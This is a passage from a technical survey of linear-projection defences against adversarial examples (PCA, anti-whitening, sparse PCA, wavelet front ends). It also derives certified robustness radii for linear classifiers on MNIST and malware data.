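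| Lowest frequencies | the $r$ slowest waves in $x$ | none | $D\log D$ | any, after mapping back |
| Random projection | $Rx$, with random $R$ | none | $rD$ | linear or fully connected |
| Sparsifying front end | $x$ rebuilt from its $K$ largest coefficients | none, for a fixed basis | $D$ to $D\log D$ | any |

In a fully connected network, every unit of the first layer uses every input number. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, slides small patterns of weights across the picture, so neighbouring pixels must still be next to each other in its input.

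### PCA as coordinates or as an image

Bhagoji and colleagues estimate that fitting PCA takes about $D^2n$ operations for the covariance matrix and $D^3$ for its eigenvectors. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, that is roughly 37 billion plus half a billion operations, which a laptop can handle and which only need to be done once. After that, the defence can reduce the computation for each image. A first layer of 100 units needs 78,400 multiplications to process 784 pixels, while projecting onto 40 components takes 31,360 and the first layer then needs only 4,000 more.

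A support vector machine learns the same classifier from the $r$ coordinates as from the rebuilt image, because a weight in the discarded subspace would add to the penalty without changing any score. A fully connected network also gets the same information from both, but the usual random starting weights are smaller when there are more inputs, so the trained networks may differ slightly.

A convolutional classifier takes an image as input, so the image has to be rebuilt from its projection. The evidence that PCA protects such classifiers is weak. Bhagoji and colleagues tested it on a network with four convolutional layers and found only a marginal gain in security. Without a defence, the network reached 98.91% accuracy on MNIST. They suspect that PCA removes local detail that the convolutional layers rely on. Since the most accurate image classifiers of the time were convolutional, anyone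 using PCA had to either accept a less accurate classifier or get very little protection.

### Anti-whitening

Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all components end up with equal variance. Bhagoji and colleagues propose the reverse, which exaggerates the differences. Anti-whitening multiplies component $i$ by $\lambda_i^{c/2}$ for some $c>0$ and discards nothing. By the earlier result on support vector machines, this changes the penalty on the weights to

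$$\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{\lambda_i^{\,c}}.$$

For the two components with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1, the penalty on a given weight is 2,500 times as large for the second as for the first at $c=1$, and about six million times as large at $c=2$. The classifier may still use the second component, but only if it is very useful.

In a neural network without an explicit penalty, anti-whitening changes how fast the network learns to use each component. If $b_i$ is the factor applied to component $i$ and $u_i$ is a first-layer weight, the weight on the original component is $b_iu_i$. The gradient for $u_i$ also contains a factor $b_i$, so each step of plain gradient descent changes the original weight $b_i^2$ times as much as it would without rescaling. Because $b_i$ is small for low-variance components, the classifier hardly uses them before training ends. An optimiser that adapts its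 step size to each weight, such as Adam, would undo part of this effect.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested anti-whitening on a network with two layers of 100 units, using an ℓ2 version of the single-step gradient attack. The last three columns compare the undefended network with both defences.

| | No defence | PCA, 40 components | Anti-whitening, $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.47% | 96.71% | 97.32% |
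| Attack success at ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 41.42% | 16.7% | 17.06% |
| Attack success at ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 72.42% | 39.19% | 34.42% |

Anti-whitening does slightly better than PCA, with higher clean accuracy for about the same protection. Raising $c$ to 3 lowers its clean accuracy to 96.83%, about the same as PCA's. However, this comparison used a weak, single-step attack. On the undefended network at a budget of 1.0, that attack succeeded 41% of the time, compared with about 65% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Because anti-whitening doesn't remove any directions, a stronger attack might well be more effective against it than against PCA.

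### Sparse PCA

An ordinary principal component usually draws on nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA gives up some variance so that each component draws on only a few. Steunou and colleagues set the two problems side by side. Both maximise the variance kept, $\mathrm{trace}(W\Sigma W^\top)$, under different constraints:

$$\text{PCA: } WW^\top = I_r, \qquad \text{sparse PCA: } \|W_j\|_2 = 1 \text{ for each row } j, \quad \|W\|_1 \le \alpha.$$

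Here $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. A row whose only nonzero entry is 1 contributes 1 to this sum, while a row of 784 entries of 1/28 has the same Euclidean length but contributes 28. A tight limit $\alpha$ therefore drives most entries to zero. On MNIST, Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component, or 39 pixels. They report that classifiers built on these components withstand attacks better than those built on PCA, but this claim needs separate scrutiny.

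The sparse problem drops the requirement that rows be orthogonal. As written, its objective allows all $r$ rows to be copies of one good direction, so a practical algorithm needs another way to keep them distinct. The components' variances no longer add up to the variance kept, because overlapping components count some of it twice. $W^\top W$ is no longer the projection onto the kept subspace, so mapping back to an image needs a different matrix. The map can also lengthen an attacker's change. For example, if two rows of length 1 have inner product 0.5, a change halfway between them comes out 1.22 times as long.

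Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, describe the standard way of keeping the components apart. It compresses each centred input with $W$, rebuilds it with a second matrix $V$, and adds an ℓ1 penalty on the rows of $W$ to the rebuilding error:

$$\min_{V,\,W}\; \sum_{j=1}^{r}\tau_j\|W_j\|_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\|x_k - VWx_k\|_2^2 \quad\text{with } V^\top V = I_r,$$

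where the numbers $\tau_j$ set the strength of the penalty. The columns of $V$ must be orthogonal, so each component has to explain something new, while the rows of $W$ are free to be sparse. The problem is not convex, so an algorithm may settle on a solution that is not the best.

Vävinggren and colleagues also derive sparsity from an attack. Consider a single component with rebuilding direction $\alpha$ of length 1 and compressing direction $\beta$. Someone who can shift every feature by up to $\delta$ can change the compressed number $\beta^\top x$ by up to $\delta\|\beta\|_1$. The worst reconstruction error is then

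$$\|x-\alpha\alpha^\top x\|_2^2 + \big(|\beta^\top x-\alpha^\top x| + \delta\|\beta\|_1\big)^2.$$

Guarding the reconstruction against an ℓ∞ attacker is thus equivalent to adding an ℓ1 penalty, which favours sparse components. An ℓ2 attacker would give a penalty of $\|\beta\|_2$ instead, which does not favour sparsity. This gives a theoretical reason to expect sparse PCA to suit ℓ∞ budgets better. The equivalence no longer holds with several components, because the attacker must use a single change to the input against all of them at once. Adversarial PCA lets the attacker shift each compressed number independently, which exaggerates the attacker's power but keeps the problem solvable.

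The method has not yet been tested as a defence. The experiments measured how well it recovers known directions in synthetic data and reconstructs genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, and they involved no classifier. A defender would also need to change the recommended $\delta$, which is a fraction $\sqrt{\ln D/n}$ of the value at which the component vanishes. For MNIST that fraction is about 1%. It shrinks as the training set grows, which suits accurate estimation of the components, but a defender would want to set $\delta$ from the attacker's budget, which does not depend on the size of the training set.

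### Projections that need no training data

Natural images have most of their content in slow waves, so one can keep those without fitting anything. In the discrete cosine transform of an $m\times m$ image, the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ has, at pixel $(i,j)$, a value proportional to

$$\cos\frac{\pi u(2i+1)}{2m}\,\cos\frac{\pi v(2j+1)}{2m}.$$

Keeping only the waves with $u$ and $v$ below 7 reduces a 784-pixel digit to 49 numbers. A low-pass filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This weakens fast waves instead of deleting them, much as anti-whitening weakens low-variance components, so the number of dimensions stays the same. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into a single value reduces the number of dimensions to a quarter.

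Fixed bases take little computation, and nobody can corrupt them by tampering with the training data, but they cannot adapt to the data. For example, cosine waves extend into the border of an MNIST image, so an attacker's changes to the always-black pixels there still reach the head, whereas PCA gives those pixels no weight.

A random projection multiplies the input by an $r\times D$ matrix of independent random numbers. It roughly preserves the relative distances among $n$ points when $r$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $\log n$, so it is often used to speed up computations. It offers little as a defence, because a random subspace keeps, on average, only a share $r/D$ of the squared length of any vector. With 331 of 784 dimensions, that is 42% of the variance, whereas PCA keeps 99%. Projecting the difference between two digits onto the random subspace shortens it to about 0.65 times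 its original length, so a white-box attacker needs a smaller perturbation to turn one into the other. Random projections are more useful as a baseline for measuring how much of PCA's effect comes from reducing the dimension alone.

### Keeping the largest coefficients of each input

The maps so far project every input onto the same subspace, whereas a sparsifying front end chooses a subspace for each input. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, use an orthonormal basis $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_D$ in which natural inputs can be written with only a few terms. The front end computes all the coefficients $\psi_k^\top x$, keeps the $K$ with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the input. For a fixed set $S$ of kept coefficients, this is an ordinary projection, but $S$ depends on the input,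 so the whole map is non-linear.

Suppose that a linear classifier with weights $w$ follows, and that the attacker knows $w$ but ignores the front end. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which without a front end would shift the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the attack leaves $S$ unchanged, the shift becomes

$$\varepsilon\,\Big|\sum_{k\in S}\big(\psi_k^\top\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)\big(\psi_k^\top w\big)\Big|.$$

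Suppose the weights are independent random numbers with mean and median zero and average absolute value $\mu$. When we multiply out one term of the sum, the products that pair different pixels average to zero. The products that pair a pixel with itself leave $\sum_i\psi_{k,i}^2\,\mu$, which equals $\mu$ because $\psi_k$ has length 1. The $K$ terms therefore add up to about $K\mu$, while $\|w\|_1$ is about $D\mu$, so the front end reduces the impact of the attack to about $K/D$ of its undefended value (Marzi and colleagues write $K/N$).

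With 16 of 784 coefficients, that share is 1/49. The result is exact only as $K$ grows. For normally distributed weights, the proof's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of 40% of this average when $K=16$. The derivation doesn't require the subspace to depend on the input, so it also covers PCA, with $r$ in place of $K$. But it assumes that the kept directions are unrelated to the weights, which is false for a classifier trained on the projected data.

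#### Why the basis functions must be localised

A white-box attacker aligns the change with the part of $w$ that survives. Marzi and colleagues bound the resulting shift by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{k\in S}|\psi_k^\top w|\,\|\psi_k\|_1.$$

The size of $\psi_k^\top w$ hardly depends on the basis, so the attack's impact depends mainly on the ℓ1 norms of the basis functions. These range from 1, for a basis function that is a single pixel, to $\sqrt D$, for one spread evenly over the image. If they grow no faster than $\log D$, the attack's impact falls to a share of at most $K/D$ times some power of $\log D$. The logarithmic factor is significant at $D = 784$, since a single factor of $\ln 784 = 6.7$ turns 1/49 into about 1/7.

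For normally distributed weights and a fixed subspace one can be more precise. Let $p_i$ be the share of pixel $i$ that lies in the kept subspace, meaning the squared length that remains when we project an image with only that pixel lit, at brightness 1. These shares add up to $K$, and the white-box attack keeps on average a share

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^D\sqrt{p_i}$$

of its original impact. The lowest possible value is $K/D$, which occurs when the subspace consists of $K$ whole pixels. The highest is $\sqrt{K/D}$, when every pixel contributes equally. For $K=16$ these are 1/49 and 1/7. A spread-out basis thus loses most of the benefit once the attacker knows about it, because the attacker can nudge hundreds of pixels to move a single coefficient.

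Localised functions also make it harder to alter the set $S$. A change within the budget moves any coefficient by at most $\varepsilon\|\psi_k\|_1$, so for inputs that need only $K$ terms, the set cannot change if the smallest kept coefficient exceeds $2\varepsilon\max_k\|\psi_k\|_1$. A typical cosine wave on a 28 × 28 image has an ℓ1 norm of about 23, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ all 16 coefficients would have to exceed 4.5. An image with 16 such coefficients has a Euclidean length of at least 18, about twice that of an ordinary MNIST digit. Marzi and colleagues therefore prefer wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns at different positions and scales.

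#### Tests on digits

They trained a linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s. The front end kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, and they retrained the classifier on the sparsified images. An attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$ reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.20% to 0%. With the front end, accuracy was 98.59% without an attack, 97.31% against an attacker who ignored the front end and 94.62% under white-box attack. The pixels in this test ran from −1 to 1, so $\varepsilon$ is half as large on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) therefore report the same accuracies at $\varepsilon=0.12$ in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*.

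The gain is impressive, but it was measured on an easy two-class task, relative to an ordinary support vector machine. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduces the same quantity directly and might have achieved much of the gain.

The white-box attack also assumed that the set of kept coefficients would not change. Marzi and colleagues found that when the front end kept more coefficients, this attack did less damage than the one that ignored the front end. An attacker with more knowledge should never do worse, so the attack was aiming at the wrong subspace. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, repair this by recomputing the set after each step:

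$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(P_{S(x+\delta^{(t)})}\,w\big),$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the kept directions. The repaired attack did better at large budgets and large $K$, which the group regards as of little practical interest. It still follows changes in the set instead of searching for the most damaging one, so 94.62% is an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

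The same paper tested the front end with a four-layer convolutional network for all ten digits, keeping 3.5% of the coefficients. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 98.97%. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, on pixels from 0 to 1, the front end raised accuracy under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts from 5.12% to 61.04%. Accuracy with the front end was 85.35% under the single-step attack, so testing with that attack alone would have greatly overstated the strength of the defence.

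Accuracy under attack also depended on how the attacker handled the selection step. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy was 65.48% when the attack treated the kept set as fixed and 64.62% when it computed gradients as if the front end were absent. It fell to 61.04% only when the attack repeatedly re-estimated the set. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, which has no fixed budget, reduced accuracy to 0.92%, but 94.18% of its images exceeded the ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. The front end thus made a convolutional network considerably more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, whereas PCA had barely helped, though the two experiments used different networks and budgets.

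### How many dimensions to keep

The most common rule is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance, such as 99%. Bhagoji and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy a classifier loses on MNIST with this many components or fewer.

| Components kept | Network, two layers of 100 | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| no PCA | 97.47% | 91.52% |
| 784 | 97.32% | 91.54% |
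| 331 | 97.35% | 91.37% |
| 100 | 97.36% | 90.89% |
| 80 | 97.25% | 90.64% |
| 60 | 97.38% | 90.47% |
| 40 | 96.71% | 89.03% |

For the network, the differences in accuracy down to 60 components are probably noise. Keeping all 784 components only rotates the data, yet it lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, and with 10,000 test images the sampling error alone is about 0.16 points. The first clear drop is at 40 components. The linear classifier starts to lose accuracy sooner because it cannot combine the remaining components in non-linear ways. Accuracy can fall more on other data. On a set of smartphone sensor readings with 561 features, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 96.67% to 94.60% at 90 components and to 91.11% at 30.

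The 99% rule keeps too many components for defence. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked the linear classifier on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, computing the perturbations without accounting for the projection. The attack succeeded on every image without PCA, on 56.7% with 331 components and on 5.9% with 100. Dropping components 101 to 331, which hold less than a tenth of the variance, lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point but removes much of the attack's effect.

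A better way to choose $r$ is to plot clean accuracy against robustness for several values and look for the bend. Bhagoji and colleagues measured robustness by the average length of the shortest white-box attack and found the bend between 80 and 60 components. Adding dimensions above the bend improved accuracy very little, and removing more below it brought essentially no robustness. At 80 components, the attack length needed to fool the classifier on half the test images was 0.95, up from 0.16 without PCA. Steunou and colleagues saw the same trade-off for small networks between 100 and 200 components, where keeping more components raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robustness.

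The bend depends on the classifier and the kind of attack, so a value of $r$ chosen for a linear classifier does not carry over to a network. One should also choose $r$ on validation data, because picking the best of several values on the test set makes the result look better than it is.

### Using labels or the attacker's budget

The share of variance kept can be a misleading guide at any threshold, because PCA ignores the labels. In Mouton's example, the noise features together hold over 99% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 99% of the variance still discards the only feature that reveals the class. Units also matter, because recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million and can move it from the last component to the first.

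The obvious remedy is to choose directions by how well they separate the classes, as linear discriminant analysis does. That can make matters worse under attack. For two classes with means $+m$ and $-m$ and covariance $C$ within each class, this method picks the direction $v$ that maximises $m^\top v/\sqrt{v^\top C v}$. In the earlier example with features A and B, it would give B, the fragile feature, most of the weight. A criterion suited to an ℓ2 attacker subtracts what the attacker can do:

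$$\frac{m^\top v - \varepsilon\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{v^\top C v}}.$$

Without an attack, B alone scores 5 and A alone scores 2. A overtakes B at a budget of about 0.006, and at 0.01 A still scores 1.98 while B scores 0. For an ℓ∞ budget, $\|v\|_1$ replaces $\|v\|_2$, which again favours sparse directions. The criterion assumes normally distributed classes and a linear head, but it shows that the best projection depends on the budget, which PCA does not take into account.

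Bhagoji and colleagues suggested optimising the linear map for both accuracy and security, but left this for future work. The nearest established method is feature selection, which is equivalent to a projection whose rows each contain a single 1. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, describe a 2015 version that chooses features to maximise both accuracy and the average size of the smallest successful attack. This version was more robust on spam and PDF malware than selecting features for accuracy alone.

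Their own experiments compared PCA with three standard feature-selection methods that use class labels, on malware data with 16 classes and more than 260 features. Two of the selection methods helped most consistently. One ranks features by how much accuracy drops when their values are shuffled, and the other by how much information they carry about the class. PCA reduced the damage to a support vector machine's accuracy but made a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to the most similar training examples, much more vulnerable to changed test inputs.

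These results provide little evidence about strong attacks. The only attack that searched for damaging changes to test inputs added the same number to every feature, so the attacker chose one number instead of 260. The study also scores a method by how much it reduces the drop in accuracy under attack, so a method can score well while making the classifier less accurate. For example, a method that lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 60%, and accuracy under attack from 50% to 40%, would score 20 points because the drop shrinks from 40 points to 20.

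Combining a projection with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its inputs, may not help either. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports experiments with a PCA layer at the input of networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Although the experimenters widened the networks to make up for the smaller input, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 40-step attack both dropped significantly in the adversarially trained networks, compared with ordinarily trained ones. The paper's explanation is that PCA minimises the distance from the data to a hyperplane, while adversarial training increases such distances. This is unconvincing because PCA fits its hyperplane to the data, whereas the network's hyperplanes divide the data. A simpler possibility is that adversarial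 training already makes the network rely less on vulnerable directions, so PCA mostly removes information the network could have used safely.

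## Computing the guarantee when the classifier is linear

When the head is linear, the defended classifier is a linear function of the original input, so a short formula gives its exact certified radius, with no need to run an attack. Non-linear heads allow only weaker guarantees, based on bounds on how fast their scores can change.

### Two classes

Let the head multiply the projected features by weights $u$ and add a constant $c$. The score of an input $x$ is then

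$$s(x) = u^\top(Wx+b)+c = v^\top x + c', \qquad v = W^\top u,\quad c' = u^\top b + c.$$

The classifier returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so the margin is $|s(x)|$. The head's weights $u$ apply to the $r$ projected features, while $v$ holds one weight for each of the $D$ original features. Steunou and colleagues give the certified radii as

$$\varepsilon_\infty(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \varepsilon_2(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|W^\top u\|_2}.$$

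The proof bounds how far a change $\delta$ can move the score. Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, no entry of $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, so

$$|v^\top\delta| \le \sum_{i=1}^D |v_i||\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^D|v_i| = \varepsilon\|v\|_1.$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|v^\top\delta| \le \varepsilon\|v\|_2$. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the score cannot reach zero and the prediction stays the same. The same argument works for any norm used to measure the attacker's change. The dual norm $\|v\|_*$ is by definition the largest value of $|v^\top\delta|$ over all changes of size at most 1, so the radius is the margin divided by the dual norm.

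Steunou and colleagues call these certificates exact, but their proof stops here. It shows that the radius is safe, not that a larger one would be unsafe. An attack supplies the other half. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Marzi and colleagues add $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$ to the input if its score is negative and subtract it if the score is positive. This moves the score towards the boundary by exactly $\varepsilon\|v\|_1$. For an ℓ2 budget, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the shortest change that reaches the boundary:

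$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|v\|_2^2}\,v.$$

The shortest change to $x$ that reaches the decision boundary has length $|s(x)|/\|v\|_2$, which is the certified radius. This change is multiplied by 1.02 so that it crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it. Any factor above 1 would work, so an attacker can succeed with any budget above the radius, and no larger radius could be certified.

With PCA the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, so $\|W^\top u\|_2 = \|u\|_2$ and one can compute the ℓ2 radius from the head without forming $W^\top u$. The ℓ∞ radius does require $W^\top u$, because $\|W^\top u\|_1$ depends on how the components spread over the pixels.

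Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives the same ℓ2 radius. Symmetric noise moves the score up as often as down, so the majority agrees with the original classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that, given the exact vote shares, the smoothing certificate for a two-class linear classifier equals the margin over $\|v\|_2$ at every noise level. Smoothing such a classifier therefore has no benefit, and estimating the vote shares from samples would make the certificate smaller.

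### More than two classes

With several classes, the head has weights $u_k$ and a score $s_k(x)$ for each class $k$. Let $p$ be the predicted class. A rival $j$ overtakes it once the attacker has used up the margin $s_p(x)-s_j(x)$, which is itself a linear function of the input with weights $W^\top(u_p-u_j)$. The two-class argument applies to each rival in turn, so the certified radius is

$$\varepsilon(x) = \min_{j\neq p}\; \frac{s_p(x)-s_j(x)}{\|W^\top(u_p-u_j)\|_*}.$$

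This radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that can bring another class's score level with the predicted class's. Any larger radius allows the class that gives the minimum to overtake it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive the formula as a special case of a guarantee for differentiable classifiers and note that it is tight for linear ones.

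The class that takes the smallest perturbation to reach may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the predicted class outscores class A by 2 and class B by 3, and the dual norms are 4 and 10. Reaching A takes a perturbation of size 0.5, while reaching B takes only 0.3.

The denominator must also use the norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. Bounding each class's score separately would instead put $\|W^\top u_p\|_* + \|W^\top u_j\|_*$ there, which gives a valid certificate but often one that is far too small. For example, adding the same large vector to every class's weights changes no prediction but increases the separate norms.

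### Limited feature values and rounding

The formulas let the attacker move every feature freely, but pixels must stay between 0 and 1. This restriction can only make attacks harder, so the certificate remains valid but may understate the true radius. For an ℓ∞ budget one can restore exactness. Let $a_i$ be how far feature $i$ can move in the harmful direction before it reaches 0 or 1. The largest loss of margin is then

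$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}|v_i|\min(\varepsilon, a_i),$$

and the radius is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which this sum equals the margin. With several classes, one solves this for each rival and takes the smallest answer.

Results in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) suggest how much the pixel-range restriction matters. Guo, Zhang and colleagues attacked linear classifiers that tell 1s from 7s with 99.17% accuracy. The average ℓ2 length of the perturbations was 2.01 for DeepFool, whose formula ignores the pixel range, and 2.32 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which stays within it. The range probably accounts for most of that 15% difference, although an imperfect search by the Carlini–Wagner attack could account for some of it.

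Computers also round numbers, which can break a guarantee that holds in exact arithmetic. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for changes within the certified radius that alter the computed prediction. They succeeded up to 23% of the time against a linear support vector machine for MNIST, and over half the time against random linear classifiers. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for every intermediate result. Rounding matters a great deal for a promise that no exception exists, but little for a comparison of two defences at a budget of 0.1, because few inputs have a certified radius close enough to 0.1 for rounding to change the result.

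### Drawing the certified-accuracy curve

A certified-accuracy curve shows, for each budget, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which no change within the budget alters the answer. For a linear head it takes four steps:

1. Compute $W^\top u_k$ for every class, and the dual norm of the difference for every pair of classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs.
2. Compute the scores of each test input. If the highest-scoring class is wrong, exclude the input from the certified count at every budget.
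3. Otherwise, divide the margin over each rival by that pair's dual norm, and record the smallest result as the input's radius.
4. At each budget $\varepsilon$, plot the number of inputs with a radius above $\varepsilon$ as a share of the whole test set.

The curve starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall.

Because the radius is exact, the curve is also the robust accuracy under the best possible attack. Bhagoji and colleagues in effect measured such a curve for their linear support vector machine on MNIST, since their white-box attack applies the DeepFool formula to $W^\top u$. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 99.04% of correctly labelled images for the undefended classifier and 19.75% for the one using 80 principal components. Multiplying the attack's failure rates by the clean accuracies of 91.52% and 90.64% gives certified accuracies of 0.9% and 72.7%. At a budget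 of 1.3, the undefended classifier had no robust images left, while one with 40 components had about 30%.

These gains are large and do not depend on the strength of the attack, but they are measured against a single undefended classifier that was exceptionally fragile.

The average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero, can hide the shape of the curve. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against relying on it, and the same weakness appears with linear heads. A classifier that certifies every input at radius 0.5 has an average of 0.5. Another that certifies a tenth of its inputs at radius 6 and gets the rest wrong has an average of 0.6, though hardly anyone would prefer it.

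### A dense and a sparse direction in four dimensions

An example with four features shows when a sparse projection helps. Suppose $W$ has a single row, either the dense direction $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ or the sparse direction $(1,0,0,0)$. We set $u=1$ and omit the constants, so the score is the projected input. Both directions have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but the ℓ1 norm is 2 for the dense direction and 1 for the sparse one.

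| Input | Direction | Margin | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | dense | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1,1,1) | sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0,0) | dense | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1,0,0,0) | sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,1,1) | dense | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| (0,1,1,1) | sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For (1,1,1,1), the sparse direction halves both the ℓ1 norm and the margin, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same and the ℓ2 radius halves. For (1,0,0,0), all the signal is in the one feature that the sparse direction keeps, and the ℓ∞ radius is four times as large. For (0,1,1,1), the sparse direction keeps none of the signal, so the margin is zero and there is no radius to certify. Sparsity enlarges the ℓ∞ radius only if it reduces the margin by a smaller factor than it reduces the ℓ1 norm.

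The same arithmetic applies to images. A component spread evenly over 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28, while one spread evenly over 39 pixels, the number that Steunou and colleagues keep, has a norm of 6.2. The sparse component gives the larger ℓ∞ radius if it keeps more than 22% of the margin. If the signal is equally strong in every pixel, the sparse component keeps 22% of the margin and the radius is the same.

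The fourfold advantage at (1,0,0,0) also depends on allowing features to go below zero. If they must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker facing the dense direction can lower only the first feature, because the other three are already at 0. The score then reaches zero only when that feature does, which takes a budget of 1, the same as with the sparse direction. Many pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so a comparison based on the unrestricted formula may overstate the benefit of sparsity there.

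The preference for sparse weights reverses when the attacker has an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The dual norm is then the largest absolute weight, which is 0.5 for the dense direction and 1 for the sparse one. At (1,1,1,1) the radius is 4 for the dense direction and 1 for the sparse one, and at (1,0,0,0) the two radii are equal. Demontis, Russu and colleagues tested this in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) on spam and on malware in PDF files, where an attacker wants to alter as few words or keywords as possible. Among support vector machines with different penalties, the one that penalised the largest weight, and so spread its weights evenly, lost accuracy most slowly under attack.

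### What a projection can add to a linear classifier

The formula for the radius also determines which linear classifier is most robust. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) restates a known result for training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Among all linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the one with the smallest dual norm has the largest radius at its least robust example. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means minimising $\|v\|_1$. Demontis and colleagues report that training against worst-case changes is equivalent to adding a penalty on the dual norm, even when the data are not separable.

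A projection requires $v$ to lie in the kept subspace. Minimising over fewer vectors can't give a smaller norm, so, measured at the least robust training example, the best classifier with a projection is no more robust than the best one without it. A projection may still help by improving generalisation to new inputs, or by compensating for training that penalised the weights too little or in the wrong norm.

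The gains that Bhagoji and colleagues measured do not contradict this, because none of their linear classifiers separated the ten digits and they measured typical test images, not the worst training example. But the result suggests an alternative to projection, which is to train a linear classifier on the original data with a stronger penalty on the right norm.

The distance between the classes sets a further limit. Take two equally common classes with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and count the radius of a misclassified input as negative. The average radius is then

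$$\frac{v^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{2\|v\|_*} \le \tfrac12\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|,$$

where the norm on the right is the attacker's. No linear classifier can exceed half the distance between the class means, on average. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) draws the same lesson from a similar bound: if the means are close together, every accurate linear classifier is fragile. Under an ℓ2 budget, a projection lowers this limit further, to half the distance between the projected means. Comparing the two distances before training shows how much of the attainable margin the projection gives up.

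Guo and colleagues use the same expression to compare sparse and dense weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the expression is largest when $v$ points along the difference between the class means, which is sparse only if the classes differ in few pixels. An ℓ∞ budget favours sparse weights, because the expression is largest when all the weight is on the pixel where the means differ most.

Their experiments agree with this. They repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ tended to rise as the weights became sparser, until clean accuracy fell. The average ℓ2 distance had already fallen very slightly after the first round, from 2.0103 to 2.0009, which gives no sign that sparsity helps against an ℓ2 attacker.

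### Whether a sparser projection enlarges the radius

Guo and colleagues made the final weights $v$ sparse, whereas sparse PCA makes $W$ sparse and leaves the head free to combine its rows. Steunou and colleagues argue that this is enough. Let $w_i$ be the column of $W$ that belongs to feature $i$. Their argument rests on two inequalities:

$$\|W^\top u\|_1 \le \|u\|_2\sum_{i=1}^D\|w_i\|_2, \qquad \|W^\top u\|_2 \le \|u\|_2\,\|W\|_{2\to2}.$$

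The last factor is the spectral norm of $W$, its operator norm when both input and output use the Euclidean norm. They reason that setting many entries of $W$ to zero shrinks its columns and thus the dual norms, which increases the certified radii.

Both inequalities are correct, but they bound the dual norms only from above, and a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller norm. Consider two projections from four features to two, each with orthogonal rows of length 1:

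$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ 0&0.6&0.8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

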